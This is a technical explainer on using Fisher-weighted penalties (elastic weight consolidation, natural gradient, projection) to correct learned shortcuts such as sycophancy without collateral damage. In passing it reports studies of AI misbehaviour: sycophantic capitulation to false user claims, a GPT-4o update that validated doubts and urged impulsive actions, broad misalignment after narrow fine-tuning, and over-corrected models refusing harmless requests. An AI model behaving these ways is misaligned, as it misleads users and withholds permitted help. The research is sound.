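# Using Fisher-weighted constraints to limit side effects when correcting unsafe model heuristics

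## What is a bad heuristic, and why does correcting one damage other behaviour?

Fisher-weighted constraints are a technique for changing one behaviour of a trained neural network while leaving its other behaviour alone. During further training, they penalise changes to the parts of the network on which the other behaviour depends, so that training mostly changes the parts that matter less. The technique is older than today's chatbots, but it has a new use in removing a bad heuristic that a chatbot learned in training, such as agreeing with whatever the user asserts.

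Such a habit is a heuristic, a shortcut that a model uses to choose its output and that works on many inputs but fails on others. Training produces shortcuts because they give the right answer on most training examples, and once a model gets most of them right, training gives it little further push towards the harder, correct rule. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested four models that decide whether one sentence implies another. One shortcut for this task is to assume that a sentence implies any sentence built from its own words. "The cat and the dog slept" does imply "the dog slept", but "the cat bit the dog" does not imply "the dog bit the cat". A standard training set contained 2,158 examples that fit this rule and only 261 that broke it. The models did well on the ordinary test, but on examples written to break this rule or one of two narrower versions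 of it, they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would score 50%.

### Two shortcuts, and when a shortcut is unsafe

Fact-checking provides a clear example. FEVER is a large collection of short claims, each of which a model must label as supported or refuted by passages from Wikipedia, or as lacking enough information. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a language model, BERT, on the claims alone, without the evidence. It still labelled 61.7% correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label, because it could use a claim's wording to predict its label. Annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation, and 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims were in claims labelled "refuted".

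A model can rely on the same cue even when it is also given the evidence. Schuster and colleagues wrote new claim-evidence pairs in which the claim's wording no longer predicted the label. A BERT model trained on claims together with evidence scored 86.2% on the original pairs but only 58.3% on the new ones, where random guessing would score about 50%.

The other example is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to confirm what the user says. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, had the user suggest a wrong answer, and asked whether the model was sure. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, dropped its correct answer 70.5% of the time on average over four sets of questions. Qwen3-8B did so 17.1% of the time.

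This shortcut also works on many inputs, since users are often right and often know things the model does not. Its origin is less settled. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it to training on human ratings. If raters favour answers that agree with them, the model learns to put agreement above correctness. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that approval fully explains it. They told four frontier models that only an independent grader would see the answer, and the user's false belief shifted the answers by about as much as before. On their account, the model is usefully revising its answer in the light of new information, but gives a bare assertion too much weight. The two accounts are compatible, since biased ratings could cause this overweighting.

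A shortcut that is sometimes wrong becomes unsafe when its errors do harm and the person relying on the model is badly placed to notice them. Sycophancy fits this description almost by definition, because the model agrees with users who need contradicting, such as someone with a false belief about a medicine. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, led it to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but none of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the whole update within days. Developers can only do this if they have a good earlier version to go back to, and otherwise they have to train the shortcut out.

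### Why one correction moves other answers

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on a set of examples. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the wanted answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) describes fine-tuning as training a model on one dataset and then improving it by training on another. A correction is fine-tuning meant to remove one heuristic.

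The trouble is that the model has one set of weights for everything. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, write down what a single step does to an answer that the step was not about. Let $g_u$ be the direction in which the weights must move to make the trained answer more likely, and $g_o$ the same for some other answer to some other prompt. With learning rate $\eta$, a step on the trained answer moves the weights by $\eta g_u$, and to a first approximation

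$$\Delta \log p(\text{other answer}) \approx \eta \, g_o \cdot g_u .$$

The dot product multiplies the two directions weight by weight and adds the results. Suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate is 0.01 and $g_u = (2, 1)$. For another answer with $g_o = (-3, 1)$, the product is −5, so one step lowers its log-probability by 0.05 and makes it about 5% less likely. An answer with $g_o = (-1, 2)$ has a product of zero, so its probability doesn't change. One with $g_o = (1, 1)$ becomes more likely, even though it wasn't trained. In a real model, the product is rarely exactly zero, and a correction takes many steps.

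Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways that correcting a heuristic can damage other behaviour. In collision, a few updates conflict strongly with an existing answer and suppress it at once. In erosion, many weak conflicts push in the same direction and add up. Collision is most likely when the model is confident in one output and the training example requires another. Correction examples very often fit this description because people choose them from cases where the model is confidently wrong.

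How much a correction damages other behaviour depends on how far the old and new examples overlap inside the network. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, analysed a simplified network in which only the last layer keeps learning. If the old and new examples activate entirely separate features, the old outputs do not change. If the new task is identical to the old one, more training does no harm either. The damage is greatest between these extremes, and their experiments with image classifiers showed the same pattern. Corrections tend to fall in this middle range because their examples look much like ordinary ones but call for a different answer.

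There is direct evidence that sycophancy shares weights with useful behaviour. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad searched two open models for the weights that most supported sycophantic answers and set 1,000 of them to zero, roughly one in ten million of the models' weights. Sycophancy fell, and general benchmark scores barely changed. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, even when those corrections would have fixed a wrong answer. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of trust in reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Repeating the sycophancy search on fresh samples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the weights for the two behaviours overlap substantially but are far from identical. In these models at least, sycophancy can't be removed by finding a part of the model that has no other function.

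### The problem and the damage

Limiting the side effects of a correction involves two sets of examples. The correction data are the examples used to train the correction. For a sycophantic assistant, these are conversations in which the user asserts something false and the desired reply disagrees. The protected data represent behaviour that should not change, such as responses to ordinary questions, harmless requests, and conversations in which the user is right. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before the correction and $\theta$ the weights after it. The aim is to lower the correction loss, $L_c(\theta)$, while keeping the model's outputs on the protected data close to those it gave at $\theta_0$. The protected data don't need correct answers, because the original model's outputs serve as the reference. As a result, its mistakes on those examples are also treated as behaviour to preserve.

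Collateral damage is unwanted change outside the target of the correction, and it comes in three kinds that call for different tests.

The best-known side effect is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. When Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned a BERT fact-checker on about 700 examples to correct its claim-only shortcut, its accuracy on the original task fell from 87% to 79%. How much a model forgets depends on the training method as well as the new material. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a small language model mathematics, science questions and tool use in two ways. Fine-tuning on worked answers raised scores on the new task but substantially lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training favours the successful ones, reached similar scores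 on the new task with little loss elsewhere.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on prompts unrelated to the training while leaving its abilities intact. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on replies rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. The rate of wrong answers on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the gap between warm and original models reached 11 points when users stated a false belief. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points in general knowledge. Two of the models were also fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold style, and these versions did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the extra errors.

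Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that fine-tuning on insecure computer code changed behaviour unrelated to code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper. This fine-tuning was not a correction, but it shows that narrow training can have broad effects, which a developer who checks only for lost ability can miss.

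Over-correction damages behaviour closely related to the heuristic being corrected. The model learns to resist users or refuse requests in general, so it contradicts people who are right and turns down harmless requests. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, collected 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. Three models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. When prompted to reason step by step instead of being fine-tuned this way, the models accepted it 60.9% to 75.2% of the time. The gap is wide, although the comparison is imperfect because it has no figures for the models with neither treatment.

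Ma and colleagues measured models before and after training, and their results are more mixed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On one fact-checking dataset, it gave way 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers 53.7 points less often when shown real evidence. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training improved both behaviours. Three of their four models showed a trade-off on three of the four datasets. For Qwen3-8B, which seldom gave way to begin with, the training did not reduce yielding on any dataset. Over-correction is therefore common but not inevitable. Refusal training has the same problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses terms close to the formula above to analyse how training a model to refuse a harmful prompt also makes it more likely to refuse a harmless prompt that the network processes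 in a similar way.

### Measuring the change

"Keep the change small" needs a number. The usual one is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the old model gives the possible answers probabilities $p_i$ and the new model gives them $q_i$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

in units called nats. Suppose a fact-checker gave "refuted" a probability of 0.9 and "supported" 0.1, and after the correction it gives 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats. Had the new model gone to 0.5 and 0.5, it would be 0.37 nats. Identical distributions give zero, and no pair gives less. The order matters: measured from the even split to the original, the same two distributions are 0.51 nats apart.

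KL divergence measures any change in a model's outputs, including improvements, and it correlates with forgetting only loosely. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task, because nobody can list everything a large model could do before fine-tuning. A curve fitted to the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image network and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its own models, methods and datasets. A straight-line fit with that correlation would account for about a quarter of the variation. Measuring the divergence on the protected data is more direct, but it covers only what those data contain.

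The remaining idea is curvature: how fast a loss rises as the weights move away from a point. Picture the change on the protected data as a height, plotted against a single weight. At the weight's original value the height is zero, and it cannot go lower, so the original value sits at the bottom of a valley and the ground there is level. For a short move $d$ the height is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} c d^2$, where $c$ is the curvature. With a curvature of 100 the valley is a narrow gorge, and a move of 0.1 costs 0.5. With a curvature of 1 it is a broad basin, and the same move costs 0.005. (Single answers do shift in proportion to the step, as in the formula for one training step, but the KL divergence averages over all the possible answers, and to first order their gains and losses cancel.)

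The Fisher matrix measures how sharply a network's behaviour changes when its weights move together in a given direction. Usually many settings of the weights would remove the heuristic about equally well. The hope is to reach one of them by moving the weights mostly in directions that have little effect on other behaviour.

Continual learning studies how a network can learn tasks one after another without losing the earlier ones. McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, sorts its methods into changes to the network's architecture, limits on how the weights move, and changes to the training regime, such as replaying old examples. These methods are candidates for correcting a heuristic because the protected behaviour can be treated as the old task and the correction as the new one. One of them, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), uses the Fisher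 matrix to set how strongly to penalise changes to each weight.

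## How does a Fisher-weighted penalty work?

In elastic weight consolidation, the Fisher matrix sets a price on moving each weight, and training trades the correction against the total cost.

### The Fisher matrix

Take a prompt $x$ from the protected data and a possible answer $y$. Let $s_{xy}$ be the gradient of that answer's log-probability, a list of how fast it rises as each weight goes up. Multiplying every entry of this list by every other entry, and by itself, gives a square table, the outer product. The Fisher matrix is the average of these tables, as Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, define it:

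$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x} \sum_y p_\theta(y|x)\; s_{xy}\, s_{xy}^\top .$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_x$ runs over the prompts. The sum runs over the model's own possible answers, each counted with the probability the model gives it, so the calculation needs no correct answers. (A common shortcut uses recorded labels instead, and this gives a different matrix.)

Suppose a fact-checker has a single weight $w$, the logarithm of the odds of "refuted" against "supported", and gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9. As $w$ rises, the log-probability of "refuted" increases at a rate of 0.1 and that of "supported" decreases at a rate of 0.9. The Fisher value is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If the probability were 0.5, the Fisher value would be 0.25, so the same small change to $w$ would shift the output distribution almost three times as much.

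With many weights, the Fisher information is a matrix. Its diagonal entry $F_i$ is the average squared slope for weight $i$, and its off-diagonal entries show whether the effects of two weights tend to reinforce or cancel each other.

### From KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

Let the weights move from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \delta$. For one prompt, the divergence between the old and new model is

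$$K(\delta) = \sum_y p_{\theta_0}(y)\,\big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y) - \log p_{\theta_0+\delta}(y)\big].$$

At $\delta = 0$ the two models are identical and $K$ is zero. Its slope there is also zero. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, the slope is

$$-\sum_y p\,\nabla \log p = -\sum_y \nabla p = -\nabla \sum_y p = -\nabla 1 = 0 .$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes must add up to 0. In the fact-checker, the average slope is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

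That leaves the curvature, the matrix of second derivatives, which is $-\sum_y p\,\nabla^2 \log p$. Differentiating $\nabla p/p$ once more gives

$$\nabla^2 \log p = \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p} - \nabla \log p\,\nabla \log p^\top .$$

Weighted by $p$ and summed, the first term vanishes for the same reason as before. The second, with its sign reversed, is the outer product averaged over the model's own answers. Averaged over prompts as well, the curvature is therefore $F$, and

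$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j .$$

*Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) gives much the same derivation. The cancellations depend on averaging over the model's own answers, which is why the definition requires them. Martens, in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), adds that the error consists of terms of third order and above in $\delta$, and that swapping the two distributions leaves the second-order term unchanged. The KL divergence is therefore nearly symmetric for small moves.

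When the fact-checker goes from 0.9 to 0.8, $w$ falls by 0.81 and the formula gives ½ × 0.09 × 0.81² = 0.030 nats, against a true value of 0.037. For a move from 0.9 to 0.89, the formula gives 0.00051 nats, against a true value of 0.00052. The approximation is accurate near the starting point and gets worse further away.

Another advantage of Fisher-weighted distance over a plain sum of squared weight changes is that it doesn't depend on the units in which a network stores its weights, as Garg and colleagues prove. If a network is rewritten so that one weight is ten times as large but has the same effect, any equivalent change to that weight is also ten times as large. The squared change is then a hundred times as large, even though the network behaves the same way. The weight's Fisher value falls to a hundredth of what it was, so the Fisher value multiplied by the squared change stays the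 same.

### The same penalty from Bayes' rule

The inventors of EWC came at it from a different direction. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, asked which weights are most probable given both the old data and the new. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(\theta|D_{\text{old}}, D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}}|\theta) + \log p(\theta|D_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant}.$$

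The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new data. The second contains all the information from the old data, and nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) describes the steps. Training on the old data ended at a peak of the second term, so the slope there is zero. Keeping only the second-order part of the Taylor expansion around that peak leaves a quadratic, and a distribution whose logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian.

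How narrow the bell is depends on the curvature at the peak. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, writes it as roughly the number of old examples times the Fisher matrix, plus a term for whatever one believed about the weights beforehand, provided that the network predicts the old data almost perfectly. EWC drops the prior term. It also keeps only the diagonal of $F$, because the full matrix for a model with a billion weights would have a billion billion entries. With the correction as the new task, the loss is

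$$L(\theta) = L_c(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2 .$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

When $L_c$ is a sum over the new examples, the Bayesian argument, taken literally, sets the penalty strength $\lambda$ to the number of old examples. But *Natural continual learning* (Kao, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers have had to re-weight the penalty by several orders of magnitude to get good results, so in practice $\lambda$ is a setting to tune.

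The KL derivation justifies the penalty better than the Bayesian one when the goal is to correct a heuristic. The Bayesian derivation assumes that the old and new data are evidence for a single right setting of the weights, and that the old weights are at a minimum of the old loss. But a correction is meant to override part of what the model learned from the old data, and a deployed chatbot may not be at a minimum for the prompts a developer chooses to protect. The KL derivation needs neither assumption, because a small weight change δ shifts the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀFδ wherever the model starts.

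### The original experiments and a correction to the method

Kirkpatrick et al. (2017) first tested EWC on handwritten digits. Each new task applied a different fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, and the network could not retrain on earlier tasks. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell as soon as training on the second began. A penalty of equal strength on every weight preserved much of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With the Fisher-weighted penalty, the network learned the new tasks and still performed well on the old ones.

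They then trained a single agent on ten Atari games in alternating blocks, with each game scored up to one point for human-level play. Without EWC, the total score stayed below one. With it, the agent learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks would have. Besides the penalty, the agent had a module for recognising the game and a few weights reserved for each one.

The researchers also added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise scaled down for weights with high Fisher values did less harm than uniform noise, so the Fisher diagonal carries information about importance. But noise restricted to weights that were irrelevant according to the Fisher matrix should have done no harm, and it did as much as the scaled noise. They concluded that their method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. This result matters more for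 corrections than the scores do, because EWC steers a correction into the weights it treats as unimportant.

Later work has confirmed the basic effect on small problems. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) split a set of small photographs into five tasks. Final average accuracy was 69.5% without a penalty and 84.9% with EWC. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found that on shuffled digits EWC beat both ordinary training and a penalty that weights all parameters equally. However, the replication did not reach the original paper's accuracy, and over ten shuffled tasks EWC had a clear advantage only on the first.

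These tests are also easier for EWC than correcting a chatbot is. Van de Ven's network had a separate output layer for each task, and in the digit experiments the shuffled pixels make inputs from different tasks look nothing alike. Kao and colleagues cite earlier findings that EWC does poorly when all tasks share one output layer and the network isn't told which task it faces. A chatbot is in the same position, because its prompts aren't labeled as correction data or protected data, and the two kinds can look almost the same.

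Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for each earlier task, centred on the weights the network had when it finished that task. Huszár showed that, from the third task on, this counts the first task twice. The network learned the second task under a penalty for moving away from the first task's weights, so a single penalty centred on the weights it had after the second task covers both tasks.

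Keeping a separate penalty for each earlier task biases training towards the older tasks, as an example with a single weight shows. Let the loss on task A be ½$w$², with its minimum at 0, and the loss on task B be ½($w$ − 2)², with its minimum at 2. Training on B with A's penalty, at $\lambda = 1$, ends at $w = 1$. The two losses add up to a quadratic centred on 1 with a curvature of 2, which is the right penalty to carry into task C. Separate penalties centred on 0 and 1 add up to a quadratic centred on 0.5, which is too close to A's minimum. Huszár proposes a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, that uses the sum of all the Fisher matrices so far. He also points out that tuning $\lambda$ separately for each task can hide the bias in experiments.

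The same mistake is easy to make with a series of corrections. If a developer removes one heuristic and then keeps the penalty centred on the original weights while removing another, the penalty pulls the model back towards weights that still had the first heuristic.

### Penalty and budget

A developer can also set a hard limit on the damage instead of penalizing it. We can compare the two methods using a small step $\delta$ from $\theta_0$, which changes the correction loss by about $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of that loss at $\theta_0$.

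With a penalty, the best step minimises $g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $g + \lambda F \delta = 0$, so

$$\delta = -\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,F^{-1} g .$$

*Understanding the Effects of Second-Order Approximations in Natural Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has the same step for a penalty on the KL divergence. With a damage budget, the best step minimises $g \cdot \delta$ subject to $\tfrac12 \delta^\top F \delta \le \varepsilon$. It uses up the whole budget, since a longer step in a useful direction always helps. The standard method for such problems introduces a multiplier $\mu$ and requires $g + \mu F \delta = 0$, which is the previous equation with $\mu$ in place of $\lambda$. The direction is again $-F^{-1}g$. Choosing the length to spend exactly $\varepsilon$ gives the closed form that *Uncertainty-Aware Policy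 Optimization* (2020) uses for reinforcement learning:

$$\delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\;F^{-1} g, \qquad \text{drop in correction loss} \approx \sqrt{2\varepsilon\; g^\top F^{-1} g}\,.$$

When $F$ is diagonal, computing $F^{-1}g$ means dividing each entry of the gradient by its Fisher value. A Fisher value of zero would make the step infinite, so implementations add a small constant to the diagonal.

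Suppose a model has two weights, with $F = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. A small change to the first weight causes a hundred times as much KL divergence in the protected outputs as the same change to the second. Lowering either weight by the same amount reduces the correction loss equally, so $g = (1, 1)$, and the budget is 0.01 nats. Then $F^{-1}g = (0.01, 1)$ and $g^\top F^{-1} g = 1.01$. The scale factor is $\sqrt{0.02/1.01} \approx 0.141$, so the step is about (−0.0014, −0.141), which lowers the correction loss by about 0.142.

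Ordinary gradient descent would move both weights by the same amount $t$. This does ½ × 101 × $t$² nats of damage, so the budget limits $t$ to 0.014, and the correction loss falls by only 0.028. The weighted step reduces the loss five times as much for the same damage. In the unweighted step, the first weight causes nearly all of the damage but only half of the reduction in loss.

In this example, a penalty strength of 7.1 gives exactly the same step as the budget. Wang, Gupta and MacLellan (2026) state in *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* that, in general, replacing the limit in a hard budget with a fixed penalty strength gives the EWC penalty. At a fixed $\lambda$, doubling the gradient $g$ doubles the step and quadruples the damage, whereas a budget keeps the damage the same. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes this kind of difficulty,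 explaining that an earlier reinforcement learning method used a constraint because a single penalty strength rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of one training run.

That earlier method, from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), uses the quadratic formula only to propose a step, then measures the real KL divergence and shortens the step if necessary. But it limits each update separately, and a correction needs a limit on the total distance from $\theta_0$. Ten steps of 0.01 nats each in the same direction cover ten times the distance of one step, so by the quadratic formula the total KL divergence is a hundred times as large, or 1 nat.

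### The route matters as well as the destination

The formula $-F^{-1}g$ describes where penalised training settles, but training starts in a different direction. At $\theta_0$ the penalty's gradient is zero, so the first step of ordinary gradient descent is $-\eta g$, the same as it would be without the penalty. The penalty pulls the weights back only after they have moved, and if it is very strong, it can overshoot. In the two-weight example with $\lambda$ = 7.1, a learning rate above about 0.003 makes the first weight swing back and forth in growing jumps. This may be why Loke and colleagues sometimes saw training diverge when they set $\lambda$ very high.

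Kao and colleagues show in a toy problem that training on the penalised loss can temporarily forget the old task on its way to a good solution, and in a less regular landscape can end up somewhere that has forgotten it for good. Their remedy keeps the same loss but multiplies its entire gradient by $F^{-1}$. In the notation used here, each step then moves the weights in proportion to

$$-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}F^{-1}g - (\theta - \theta_0),$$

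so that it avoids sensitive directions from the start and still returns towards the old weights. On a series of tasks for recurrent networks, this learned all six without catastrophic forgetting. The ordinary way of minimising the same loss, at the Bayesian setting of $\lambda$ = 1, failed badly. Raising $\lambda$ to between 100 and 1,000 largely repaired it. Their explanation is that at high $\lambda$, the popular optimiser Adam ends up rescaling the gradient in a similar way, which would also account for some of the puzzling re-weighting that EWC needs.

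The natural gradient method multiplies gradients by an inverse Fisher matrix, normally that of the task being trained. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the Fisher matrix of the earlier tasks instead, calls this the co-natural gradient, and reports that it consistently reduced forgetting.

### Projection

Projection goes further and removes the sensitive part of each gradient altogether. In the simplest version, a developer stores gradients from the old task as the columns of a matrix $G$. Each new gradient $g$ then becomes

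$$g_{\text{proj}} = g - G\,(G^\top G)^{-1} G^\top g .$$

The subtracted term is the part of $g$ that some combination of the stored gradients can reproduce. The remainder is at right angles to all of them, so to first order the step leaves the stored old outputs unchanged. Garg and colleagues argue that the ordinary definition of a right angle is the wrong one because it ignores how strongly each weight affects the outputs, so they use the Fisher matrix to define the angle. *CrispEdit* (2026) applies projection to language model edits. It finds the directions in which the loss on general capabilities curves most and removes them from the edit's gradient.

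Kao and colleagues show that two earlier projection methods approximate the same $F^{-1}$. The inverse Fisher matrix multiplies the gradient by a small number in sensitive directions and a large one elsewhere, and projection replaces these numbers with zero and one. In the two-weight example, projection would leave the first weight unchanged and use the whole budget on the second. The correction loss would fall by 0.141, almost the same as with the weighted step.

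Projection does not pull the weights back toward $\theta_0$, and training stops only at a minimum of the new task's loss. Methods that only approximate a projection still allow a little movement in the blocked directions, so a long enough run can reach that minimum and forget the old task. Even an exact projection does not limit movement in directions rated harmless, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues' noise test suggests that some of those ratings are wrong.

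### When the constraint blocks the correction

The two-weight example worked well because changing the harmless weight was enough to make the correction. If the Fisher matrix and budget stay the same but $g = (1, 0.01)$, the correction depends almost entirely on changing the sensitive weight.

| Drop in correction loss for 0.01 nats of damage | $g = (1, 1)$ | $g = (1, 0.01)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher-weighted step | 0.142 | 0.0142 |
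| Unweighted step | 0.028 | 0.0141 |
| Projected step | 0.141 | 0.0014 |

The weighted step now achieves a tenth of its earlier drop, which is no better than the unweighted step. Projection does worst because it removes the only direction that was much use. The drop grows with the square root of the permitted damage, so getting back to 0.142 would take a full nat of damage, a hundred times the original limit. No choice of $\lambda$ avoids this, because a value high enough to prevent the damage also blocks the correction.

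Wang and colleagues describe the same failure for a sequence of tasks. EWC constrains the network too tightly to learn a new task whose solution lies far outside the region that the penalties allow. With one set of protected data, the allowed region always contains the original model, but it may contain no model without the heuristic.

How often this happens depends on how much the heuristic shares with the protected behaviour. Many weight settings of a large network perform equally well, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought one suited to the new task probably lies close to the old weights. But their measurements are a reason for caution about corrections. They compared the Fisher matrices of pairs of digit tasks. When the shuffling affected most of the image, the network used different weights for the two tasks in the early layers but shared weights near the output. When it affected only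 a small patch, the network used similar weights for both tasks throughout. Correction data resemble the second case, because the prompts look familiar but call for a different answer. The overlap that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found between sycophancy and trust in reliable sources is another reason for caution.

Sometimes the developer's choice of protected data creates the conflict. If the data include conversations in which the model agreed with a user who happened to be right, the Fisher matrix will give high weight to the parameters that produced the agreement. If the model agreed because of the shortcut rather than a judgement about the facts, the constraint protects the heuristic that the correction is supposed to remove.

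## Does the penalty really bound the damage?

Even with well-chosen protected data, a Fisher-weighted penalty limits only $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$. The actual change in the model's outputs can be larger.

The limit on the formula is easy to derive. The penalty is zero at the start, so if training ends with a lower total loss than it began with, the correction loss must have fallen by at least as much as the penalty has risen:

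$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta \;\le\; L_c(\theta_0) - L_c(\theta).$$

Suppose the model at first gave every wanted answer a probability of 0.1. The correction loss then starts at 2.3 and cannot fall below zero, so with $\lambda = 100$ the formula's final value cannot exceed 0.023 nats. This ceiling depends on both $\lambda$ and the starting correction loss.

### What a true bound would need

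The exact divergence is the quadratic formula plus a remainder:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta + R(\delta).$$

The textbook result about $R$ is a limit. For a sufficiently regular model with one parameter, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) states that the KL divergence divided by the squared step tends to half the Fisher information as the step shrinks to zero. A developer can conclude nothing from this about a step of any particular size. *CrispEdit* assumes that the network is twice continuously differentiable, meaning that its curvature exists and changes without jumps. This is enough for the limit but not for a bound, because the curvature could still change very quickly.

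A bound needs a cap on the third derivatives, which measure how fast the curvature itself changes. If none of them exceeds $M$ in size anywhere between the old and new weights, then

$$|R(\delta)| \le \frac{M}{6}\Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|\Big)^3 .$$

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) derives this for small changes to a network's input, and the algebra is the same for its weights. In the one-weight fact-checker that goes from 0.9 to 0.8, $M$ is 0.096 and the weight moves by 0.81, so the remainder is at most 0.0085 nats. Adding that to the estimate of 0.030 gives an upper bound of 0.038, just above the true value of 0.037.

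The same bound is useless for a large network. When it is written in terms of the ordinary length of $\delta$, it includes a factor of the number of weights to the power 3/2, which is about 30 trillion for a billion weights. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) avoids that factor by using the largest combined effect of the third derivatives in any direction. But this value must also hold at every point between the old and new weights, and calculating it directly for a large language model is far from feasible.

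A more basic problem is that the remainder depends on the ordinary size of the weight change, while the penalty limits only its Fisher-weighted size. Weights with Fisher values near zero can therefore move a long way with almost no penalty. Suppose two weights $u$ and $v$ affect the fact-checker only through their product, and both start at zero. Changing either one alone has no effect, so every entry for them in the Fisher matrix is zero, including the off-diagonal ones. If $u$ moves to 0.9 and $v$ to −0.9, the log-odds of "refuted" fall by 0.81 and its probability drops from 0.9 to 0.8. The true divergence is 0.037 nats, but the formula gives zero. Effects like this may partly explain why noise confined to supposedly irrelevant weights did so much harm in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' test.

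Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, bound the error in another way, for networks that output numbers and train on squared error. They compare the network's real outputs with those of a linear approximation around the old weights. The average squared gap is at most $\tfrac{\beta^2}{3}\|\delta\|^4$, where $\beta$ limits how fast the network's slopes change as its weights move. It follows that

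$$\text{root-mean-square change in output} \;\le\; \sqrt{\delta^\top K \delta} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt3}\,\|\delta\|^2 ,$$

with $K$ in the role of the Fisher matrix. A Fisher-weighted penalty controls the first term only. A developer who wants a real bound must also limit how far the weights move in the ordinary sense, for instance with a small equal penalty on all of them.

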